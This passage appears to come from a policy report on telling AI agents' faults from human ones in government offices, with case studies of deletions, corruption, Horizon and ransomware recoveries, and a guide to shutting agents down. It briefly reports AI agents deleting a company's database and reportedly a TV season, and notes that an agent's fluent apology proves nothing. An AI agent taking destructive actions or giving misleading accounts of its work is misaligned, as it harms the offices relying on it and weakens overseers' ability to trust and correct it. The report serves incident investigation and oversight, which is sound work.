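Even an 83% chance that the agent was at fault is weak evidence of misaligned aims. If 19 out of 20 harmful payments by agents are honest mistakes, that 83% is made up of a 79% chance of a mistake and a 4% chance of misalignment. A private account also doesn't rule out that a person told the agent to pay, so the investigator still has to read the instructions in the log. The calculation also leaves out the possibility of an outside attacker, which would lower the probabilities for both the agent and the insider.

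### Replaying the task

An investigator can also give the agent the same task and documents in a sandbox and see whether it makes the payment. Suppose agents that made such a payment do so again in half of these tests, while agents that a person framed make it in 5%. If the agent made the payment in the test, the odds that it made the original one would rise tenfold. In the case of the shared account, that would raise the probability from 9% to 50%.

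A replay that doesn't reproduce the error is less informative. If the payment was a slip that the agent makes once in every 100 attempts at the task, the agent has a 74% chance of completing 30 replays without repeating it. The replay may also leave out something important, as some of the rebuilt incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* did at first.

Asking the agent what happened is easier, but its answer is poor evidence. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, describes an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus that wiped a company's data and then wrote an apology, but a language model can write an equally fluent apology for something it didn't do.

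### The deleted television season

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the edited season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. Its anonymous sources claimed that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. Headlines such as TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* soon followed.

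The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a technical fault. Its own news desk repeated the claim that AI was to blame, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*. TV4 then announced that its inquiry had found the cause to be a "human factor" at Mastiff and "not AI", as The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports. Utley's *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI* quotes the denial under a title that still blames AI.

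Human error is the better-supported explanation, because TV4 gave its finding publicly while the newspaper's sources were anonymous. But neither side is reported to have produced a log. TV4's programme director also worded one denial carefully, saying that an AI agent had not acted "independently", and added that most production companies now use AI. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* concluded that she had not ruled out AI entirely. The phrase "human factor" could cover an employee who used an AI tool to tidy the server and approved the wrong deletion.

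A similar ambiguity arose at Amazon after a series of outages. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was a user error that Amazon's systems had allowed to spread. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had originally listed changes made with the help of generative AI as a factor. Both accounts could be accurate if, say, an engineer approved a faulty change that an AI tool had suggested. An office that records only "human error" or "AI error" would lose some of the information it needs to prevent a repeat.

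Published reports of agent incidents seem to be seldom wrong about whether AI was involved. When the Texas A&M team checked its 253 records against better sources, 168 were right and 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Sources contradicted only 2, including the Swedish one, and the other 7 remained unconfirmed. This check can only find cases where someone wrongly blamed an agent, because if an office dismisses a clerk for an agent's mistake, the case never enters a catalogue of agent incidents.

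### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on Albania's government services portal. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, made it a minister and promised it would help keep corruption out of public tenders. Three months later, prosecutors placed the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella, under house arrest.

Prosecutors accuse the two officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that prosecutors had charged both officials and two technology company owners but had indicted none of them. The investigation was still under way in October, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*, and the accusations remain unproven.

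The accusations listed in Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* are all against officials, businessmen or a former deputy police director, not the AI. IntelliNews reports that the development of Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

The alleged methods didn't need AI either. Tirana Times' *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings* (2025) describes a court file in which prosecutors claim that officials kept competitors out by demanding security clearances for work that involved no secrets. In August 2025, a month before Diella became a minister, men posing as investigators allegedly kidnapped a businessman and forced him to withdraw his appeals.

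Diella may not have judged any tenders even after its appointment. El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that the head of Albania's procurement agency said in September 2026 that the project was "still in development" and that its technical specifications had only just been written. It also found no sign that anyone had used Diella's platform for wrongdoing. If Diella had no part in the tenders, it can't have rigged them, and this would clear it more convincingly than any study of its reasoning could.

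Some coverage blurs the difference between the AI and its makers. El País (Uruguay), in its headline, describes the AI minister itself as "wrapped up" in a tender plot. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement, which goes further than the prosecutors' reported accusations. BB.LV's *Albania's Virtual Minister of Artificial Intelligence Suspected of Bribery* (2025) reported as news that Diella had taken a bribe of 14 bitcoins, but the story came from Newsbar, a Croatian satirical site. Meduza (2025) reports that the speaker of Russia's lower house of parliament repeated the story to Vladimir Putin as fact.

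Diella has also received credit that it may not deserve. Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, a summary of a New York Times article, mentions a German think tank's finding in December 2025 that the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. That finding is hard to reconcile with the project's specifications, which were unfinished for most of the following year.

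If Diella starts to evaluate bids, it will be harder to tell its faults from people's. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, raised the possibility in the New York Times that its creators could set it to let dubious contracts through. A rigged scoring rule would then look like the AI's own decision. AKSHI runs Diella and much of the state's digital infrastructure, so an agency whose leaders were under suspicion could also hold the evidence.

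Nobody has named a person who is legally responsible for Diella's decisions. According to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa*, opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or enabled a fraud, and whether that person would be the programmer. The main opposition party has since taken the question of responsibility to the Constitutional Court. The government promises that Diella's decisions will be auditable but has not fully explained how it will oversee tenders.

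### Convictions over a faulty accounting system

Britain's Post Office blamed the people who ran its branches for faults in its accounting software. The software, Horizon, was built by Fujitsu and introduced from 1999, and it sometimes showed cash shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office treated many of these shortfalls as theft or false accounting, and courts convicted hundreds of branch operators. Horizon was ordinary software, but clerks could likewise be blamed for errors made by an AI agent that writes to their office's accounts.

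One Horizon fault froze the screen while a branch was confirming a delivery of cash, and each further key press recorded the delivery again. In 2015 a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, received £8,000 that Horizon recorded four times, which created a false shortfall of £24,000. The log correctly showed whose account the four entries came from, but that person had meant to make only one.

Either theft or a software fault could cause a shortfall, so the shortfall alone did little to show which had occurred. The Post Office often treated it as proof of theft. English courts made this easier by presuming that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. The accused could rarely do so, because Fujitsu held the detailed records.

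In 2019 the High Court in London ruled that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the branch knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. A branch's records were therefore more like the shared account in the Bayesian example than the private one.

Britain is a rich country with experienced judges and a free press, yet that ruling came 20 years after Horizon was introduced. More than 500 of the victims sued together, with outside investors paying for the case, and forced the Post Office to hand over records of known faults. If a ministry in a poor country accuses a clerk because of its agent's mistake, the clerk may find no lawyer who can demand the agent's log and no expert who can read it.

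### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, thieves sent 35 payment orders worth almost $1 billion to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh's central bank kept an account. They used the central bank's own connection to SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to send each other payment orders, so the orders appeared to the Federal Reserve to come from the central bank itself. Most of the orders failed, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines.

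US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer in 2018 and described how the hackers had sent malicious emails to the bank's staff. A senior police investigator in Bangladesh had told Reuters in December 2016 that some of the bank's officials deliberately exposed its systems. The head of a government inquiry there blamed five officials for carelessness and called them indirect accomplices.

These accounts can all be partly true. Evidence of foreign hackers does not clear the staff, since hackers may have inside help. A careless official can leave the same openings as a corrupt one, so to prove deliberate help, investigators would need evidence such as messages or payments between an official and the thieves.

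Weak equipment made the dispute harder to settle. Police told Reuters that the bank had no firewall and used second-hand network switches that cost about $10. Better switches would have kept records of what the thieves did on the network. The thieves' malware also stopped a printer from printing the usual payment confirmations. If the bank had connected an AI agent to its payment system, the police would also have had to work out whether the agent was at fault, using the same poor records.

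### What each mistake does to later detection

An office that wrongly blames its agent may rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off while the thief keeps a job and a login. Other staff may also learn that they can hide a theft by using the agent's account. As more of them do so, the account name becomes weaker evidence against the agent. If the ratio in the Bayesian example fell from 100 to 10, the chance that the agent was responsible would fall from 83% to 33%, and the office would find it harder to recognise a real fault in the agent. This is still a prediction, because none of these cases involves an official who got away with theft by blaming an AI agent.

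Horizon is much better evidence of the harm from blaming people by default. The software kept producing false shortfalls while the Post Office prosecuted the people who reported them. Some branch managers covered the shortfalls with their own money, which kept the fault from showing in the accounts. Clerks who work beside an AI agent could also stop reporting its mistakes for fear of being blamed, even though they are often best able to spot them.

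The habit of blaming people also distorts later investigations. Suppose an office has 20 thefts and one agent fault a year, and records them all as theft. After five years its files show 105 thefts and no agent faults. An investigator relying on those files might start with odds of 100 to 1 against the agent being responsible, instead of 20 to 1. Evidence that should have raised the probability that the agent was responsible to 83% would then raise it to only 50%.

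A well-run office could make this mistake too. In the earlier comparison of two operators, the strong operator did not know about 3 of the harms its agent caused. If its reviewers noticed the same harms but always blamed a colleague, the number of harms it did not know its agent had caused would rise to 8.

An office can reduce both mistakes by allowing "cause unknown" as a finding. In the meantime, it can suspend system access for both the agent and the suspect without accusing either, although a small office may struggle to work without them. Someone who neither runs the agent nor works for its supplier should make the final decision, since operators and suppliers both have reasons to prefer blaming a person.

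A supreme audit institution can also compare cases across offices. The Post Office's victims could not easily do this, and many remember being told that nobody else had their problem. Suppose 200 district offices use the same agent, and in a normal month theft causes a certain kind of shortfall in two of them. If 12 offices report that shortfall in the month after an update to the agent, an investigator in any one of them might still suspect a clerk. But if thefts in different offices are independent, the chance of 12 or more such thefts in one month is about one in a million, so the auditor should examine the update before anyone accuses the clerks. The offices must report shortfalls in the same way for this to work, and it can't help a ministry that is the only user of its agent.

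## Case reports on shutting down and restoring government systems

An office that suspects its AI agent of making bad payments may have to shut it down before anyone knows the cause. Staff then have to repair the records and keep serving the public without the agent. The earlier formula leaves out this stage because it counts a harm as detected whether or not the office can undo it.

There seems to be no well-documented case of a low-capacity state stopping a misbehaving AI agent. The nearest evidence comes from cyberattacks and accidents that forced governments to switch off their systems and rebuild them. Most of the attacks used ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Ransomware is easier to notice than an agent's errors, which may go undetected for weeks. It may also do more damage, because attackers target as much as they can,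 including backups, while a faulty agent might damage only one database.

### Costa Rica in 2022

In April 2022 the criminal group Conti began attacking Costa Rica's government. *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, published by the NATO-linked cyber defence centre CCDCOE, reports that the targets included 27 public institutions. The finance ministry shut down its tax and customs platforms so that investigators could examine them. The tax platform came back after eight weeks and the customs platform after almost ten. Two months into the outage, the ministry still could not say when the customs platform would return, according to QCostarica's *TICA platform remains down two months after Conti cyberattack*.

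Customs officers processed cargo on paper, and business groups complained of three- or four-day waits to move a container. The government also couldn't update its payroll, so it paid people from old lists. The education ministry estimated that this affected 16,000 of its workers, 3,000 of whom received nothing. Officials then corrected payments with a form that staff filled in by hand.

An office that stops a payroll agent could also reuse an old payroll list, but only if that list is correct. If the agent has been making mistakes for months, last month's list will contain them.

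On 31 May a second group attacked the social security fund, which runs public hospitals. Staff noticed unusual traffic at about two in the morning and turned off every critical system. The fund also switched off the emergency version of its medical records as a precaution, so hospitals worked on paper. Almost 17,000 patients missed appointments in the first two days.

Microsoft and the governments of the United States, Israel and Spain helped with the recovery. Lawfare, an American publication on security and law, notes that Costa Rica already had an agreement with Spain and could use it quickly. But donated tools are of little use to an office with nobody to install them, and the president said that the fund had installed protective software donated by Spain on fewer than 15 computers before the second attack. A year later, Contraloría General de la República (2023), the country's audit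 institution, found that the health ministry did not manage cybersecurity risks.

### Indonesia in 2024

Ransomware struck Indonesia's temporary national data centre in Surabaya on 20 June 2024. It disrupted immigration, airport and student registration services, among others. The head of the cyber security agency said 98% of the government data in the centre had no backup, Reuters reported.

The centre had capacity for backups. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Bulk of Indonesian data hit by cyber attack not backed up* (2024), the communications minister said that using it was optional and that agencies had gone without backups because of tight budgets. Compulsory, centrally funded backups could have prevented much of the loss.

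Offices with backups recovered sooner. By 26 June the government had restored data for 44 of 282 affected institutions because those 44 had relatively good backups (da Costa, 2024). Airport immigration services returned after officials moved their data to Amazon Web Services, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A cloud company can supply working computers within days, but it can't restore records that have no surviving copy. Analysts told The Jakarta Post (2024) that the government would have to collect the missing data again.

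Indonesia's government refused to pay the $8 million ransom, and on 3 July the attackers released the decryption key for free. If an AI agent deleted an office's files, no key could restore them. Fulcrum's *Indonesia’s National Data Centre Ransomware Attack* says essential services were heavily disrupted for four to seven days or more. It also criticises the ministry, the cyber agency and the telecoms company Telkom for blaming each other.

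### Vanuatu in 2022

Vanuatu, a Pacific island nation of about 320,000 people, lost its government computer systems on 6 November 2022, the first day of a new government. The new officials could not get email accounts, and staff switched to pen and paper, according to Michigan Public (2022). Islands Business' *Vanuatu ransomware attack a lesson for others* adds that taxes went unpaid, hospitals cancelled operations, and officials opened personal Gmail accounts to reach the public.

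Accounts of how long the outage lasted differ widely. NSCS's *Cyber Security in Vanuatu*, a government document, says all government systems were down for over 11 days. SecurityWeek describes weeks without emergency phone lines, and Tech Monitor says rebuilding the servers took several months. These figures probably measure different stages of the recovery. An office that reports how quickly it recovered from an agent's mistake should therefore say whether it measured the time until the first service was restored or the last.

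Vanuatu replaced some of its hardware and relied heavily on Australian experts. It had fewer alternatives than a larger country, since one network carried the email, phone lines and records. An agent running on such a network could be difficult to stop, because staff might have no other way to contact each other or the supplier.

### South Korea in 2025

A fire on 26 September 2025 shut down 709 South Korean government systems at a state data centre in Daejeon. Workers had been moving lithium batteries without cutting the power to all of them. The government took 95 days to restore all the systems. Costa Rica restored its tax and customs platforms in less time, but the Korean total includes many minor systems.

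South Korea has plenty of money and engineers, but its state auditor found basic faults in its government backups. Only 54 of the 709 systems had a disaster recovery system, and staff used seven of those recovery systems to restore services, according to Herald Business, a Seoul newspaper. Backups for another 237 systems were kept in the same server room as the originals. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that the auditor put the damage at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), almost six times the data centre's estimate.

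The worst permanent loss was a shared drive used by 125,000 officials. The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reports that the government had not backed it up because it was large, slow storage. Officials believed final reports had survived in a separate approval system, but drafts and working files had not. An agent's working notes would be just as easy to leave out of a backup, although an investigator might need them.

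The Korea Times (2025) reported that while the systems were down, people had to file complaints in person at community centres and contact crematoriums one by one. South Korea could pay for a much better system afterwards. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems* reports that the government plans to run its 76 most important systems at two data centres each, so that it can restore them within an hour. A poor ministry can't afford that, but it could keep a copy of its records in another building, which would be safer than the arrangement for those 237 systems.

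### What capacity scores leave out

Costa Rica had a national incident response team when Conti attacked, and Indonesia had a national cyber agency. The number of countries with such teams therefore doesn't measure how many could restore a pension database. A response team can advise ministries and coordinate outside help, but each ministry has to make its own backups before an attack.

In *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth*, Albayaydh and Flechais (2026) make a similar criticism of cybersecurity scores. The most common scoring model has been used in more than 120 assessments in over 85 countries. Assessors mainly hold workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil society groups, then rate the maturity of the country's institutions. Albayaydh and Flechais argue that a country can score well for running an awareness campaign even if it reached few people. They group the International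 Telecommunication Union's Global Cybersecurity Index with this model because it also rates institutions.

Their own evidence is about household privacy, mainly in Jordan, not about restoring government systems. They accept that workshops are a sensible way to assess national institutions, but officials at a workshop can truthfully describe a backup policy that half the ministries ignore. It would be more useful to ask each ministry to restore one system from its backup and record how long it takes.

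### Stopping an agent step by step

The table divides the work between the ministry and its supplier, meaning the company that hosts the model or rents out the computers. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has to do all of this work itself.

| Step | What a supplier can do | What only the state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Find every running copy | List the agents on its own platform | Search its own computers and ask its other suppliers |
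| Revoke credentials | Cancel the keys to the model | Close the agent's accounts in government databases |
| Halt scheduled jobs | Stop jobs on its own platform | Cancel payments and letters waiting in other systems |
| Preserve logs | Keep its record of requests and answers | Save database logs and records of who approved what |
| Restore data | Recover backups that it stores | Decide which version of a record is correct |
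| Resume by hand | Provide temporary computers | Authorise staff to decide cases, and supply the forms |

Staff should immediately revoke the credentials they know about rather than wait to finish the search for copies, which can take a long time. South Korea first counted 647 stopped systems and learned the true number, 709, almost two weeks after the fire, when it restored its internal management software, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. The best list of systems was in that software, which had also stopped. 김 (2026) reports in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'* that the emergency manual was on one official's PC. A ministry should therefore print its list of agents and the phone numbers of its bank and suppliers.

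Cancelling the key to a hosted model stops the agent from choosing new actions, but its database account stays open to anyone who has the password. Offices also forget to close accounts. About 3,000 retired contract teachers in South Korea could still log in to an education system, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hackers breach all tested public-sector systems in Korean audit board's simulated cyberattack* (2026). Their education office was not part of a scheme that links accounts to personnel records so that access ends when someone leaves. That scheme would not help with an agent, because an agent has no personnel record. If the agent shares a clerk's login, closing the account also locks out the clerk, who may be needed to do the work by hand.

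Scheduled jobs can continue after the agent has stopped. If the agent prepared a payment file on Monday for the bank to process on Friday, the bank will pay everyone in the file unless an official with the right authority tells it not to.

Staff should copy the logs before they reinstall anything, and ask the supplier for its records before it deletes them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) recommends keeping the agent's log and also records of design decisions, which may show whether a management choice contributed to the incident.

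Cutting power to a whole server can make recovery harder. In Daejeon, staff cut power to undamaged server rooms to keep the damage from spreading, but skipping the normal shutdown steps slowed the restart, according to The Asia Business Daily's *87 Administrative Systems Restored*. An office can usually stop an AI agent without this problem by closing the agent's accounts and leaving the database running.

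### Restoring the right records

An office discovers ransomware within hours or days, so a recent backup is usually enough. To recover from an AI agent's mistakes, the office needs a backup from before the first mistake, which may be much older.

Suppose a pension ministry backs up its database every night and keeps each copy for 14 days. Its agent begins to enter wrong amounts on 1 March, and a clerk notices on 22 March. The oldest backup is from 8 March, so every copy contains at least a week of errors. If the ministry kept backups for 30 days, it would still have a clean one from 28 February. But OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover its agent's access to the Australian portal, and after a delay that long, even 30 days of backups would not include a clean copy.

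Restoring even a clean backup may be a poor remedy because it also erases correct work. If staff make 500 correct changes a day and the agent makes 10 wrong ones, restoring the February copy would remove 10,500 correct changes along with 210 wrong ones. Reversing only the agent's changes would be better, but this requires a log of each record's contents before the agent changed it. Staff would also have to check for later decisions based on the wrong amounts.

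Resuming work by hand creates its own backlog. If the agent decided 400 applications a day and staff can decide 150, the backlog grows by 250 a day. With a five-day working week, 10,000 people would be waiting after eight weeks, which is how long Costa Rica's tax outage lasted. Someone would also have to type the paper decisions into the database later. An office could find out how many cases its staff can manage by switching the agent off for one ordinary day every few months.

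### What rollback cannot undo

A rollback restores the office's records but doesn't undo what has already happened outside it. After a wrong payment, the database can show the correct balance while the money is still in someone else's account. Costa Rica's government promised unions that it would pay workers what it owed them and recover any overpayments later, which meant asking people for money they might already have spent.

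An office also can't take back information it has disclosed. *Costa Rica declares state of national cyberemergency* (2022), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, reports that attackers stole about 672 gigabytes from Costa Rican institutions and published almost 97% of it. Restoring the servers didn't help the people whose information was in those files. If an agent emails medical records to the wrong address, the office can warn the patients and ask the recipient to delete the records, but it can't be sure that no copy remains.

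The harm caused by missing help may be the hardest to repair. When an agent wrongly stops a disability benefit, the ministry can pay the arrears three months later, but the money won't undo an eviction or a missed course of treatment. Some people may not reapply after a refusal, so the office would have to use the agent's log to find them.

Delaying an action can keep it reversible for longer. If a ministry holds each new payment for a day, it can cancel any mistake it notices in that time. The hold doesn't help with mistakes that nobody notices, and it would be unsuitable for emergency aid. If an AI agent decides to stop someone's benefits, the safer delay is to keep paying until a person has confirmed the decision.

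### Why officials may be slow to stop an agent

Officials hesitate when stopping a problem could itself cause damage. In Daejeon, data centre staff asked firefighters to avoid using water because it might harm the network. Herald Business reported that firefighters began spraying about three hours after the fire started, when it was already out of control. Costa Rica's social security fund turned off its systems almost immediately. One difference is that the fund could switch its computers back on, while water might have ruined the ones in Daejeon. Officials may be quicker to stop an AI agent if they have practised restarting it.

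Stopping an agent is more disruptive when an office depends on it. Suppose an agent decides 400 applications a day in an office whose staff can decide only 150. The office receives a warning that 5% of the agent's decisions, or 20 a day, may be wrong, and the official in charge thinks there is a 20% chance that the warning is right. Leaving the agent on would then result in an average of 4 wrong decisions a day, while stopping it would delay 250 applicants a day. The official would stop it only if a wrong decision seemed more than about 60 times as bad as a delay.

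If the office still had enough clerks to decide 350 applications a day, stopping the agent would delay only 50 people, and the threshold would fall to about 12 times. An office that cuts its clerks after deploying the agent may therefore ignore a warning that it would have acted on before the cuts. Stopping the agent also causes certain, visible delays that the people waiting will complain about, while the wrong decisions may never be discovered.

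Instead of switching the agent off, an office could let it draft decisions for clerks to approve, or let it grant applications but not refuse them. Either option would delay fewer people than a shutdown, but both require software with separate permissions for these actions, which many offices lack.

A ministry also can't count on a regulator to step in. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that even the European Union's AI Act splits duties between the model's provider, the system's provider and the organisation using the system, and that regulators lack suitable tools to intervene in an agent's actions. After the Indonesian attack, three organisations argued over who was responsible. A ministry can reduce the risk of such a dispute by naming one official, and a deputy for nights and holidays, authorised to stop the agent without asking anyone. It could also write down in advance what requires a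 stop, such as three confirmed wrong payments in a day, so that the official doesn't have to weigh the complaints of everyone in the queue.
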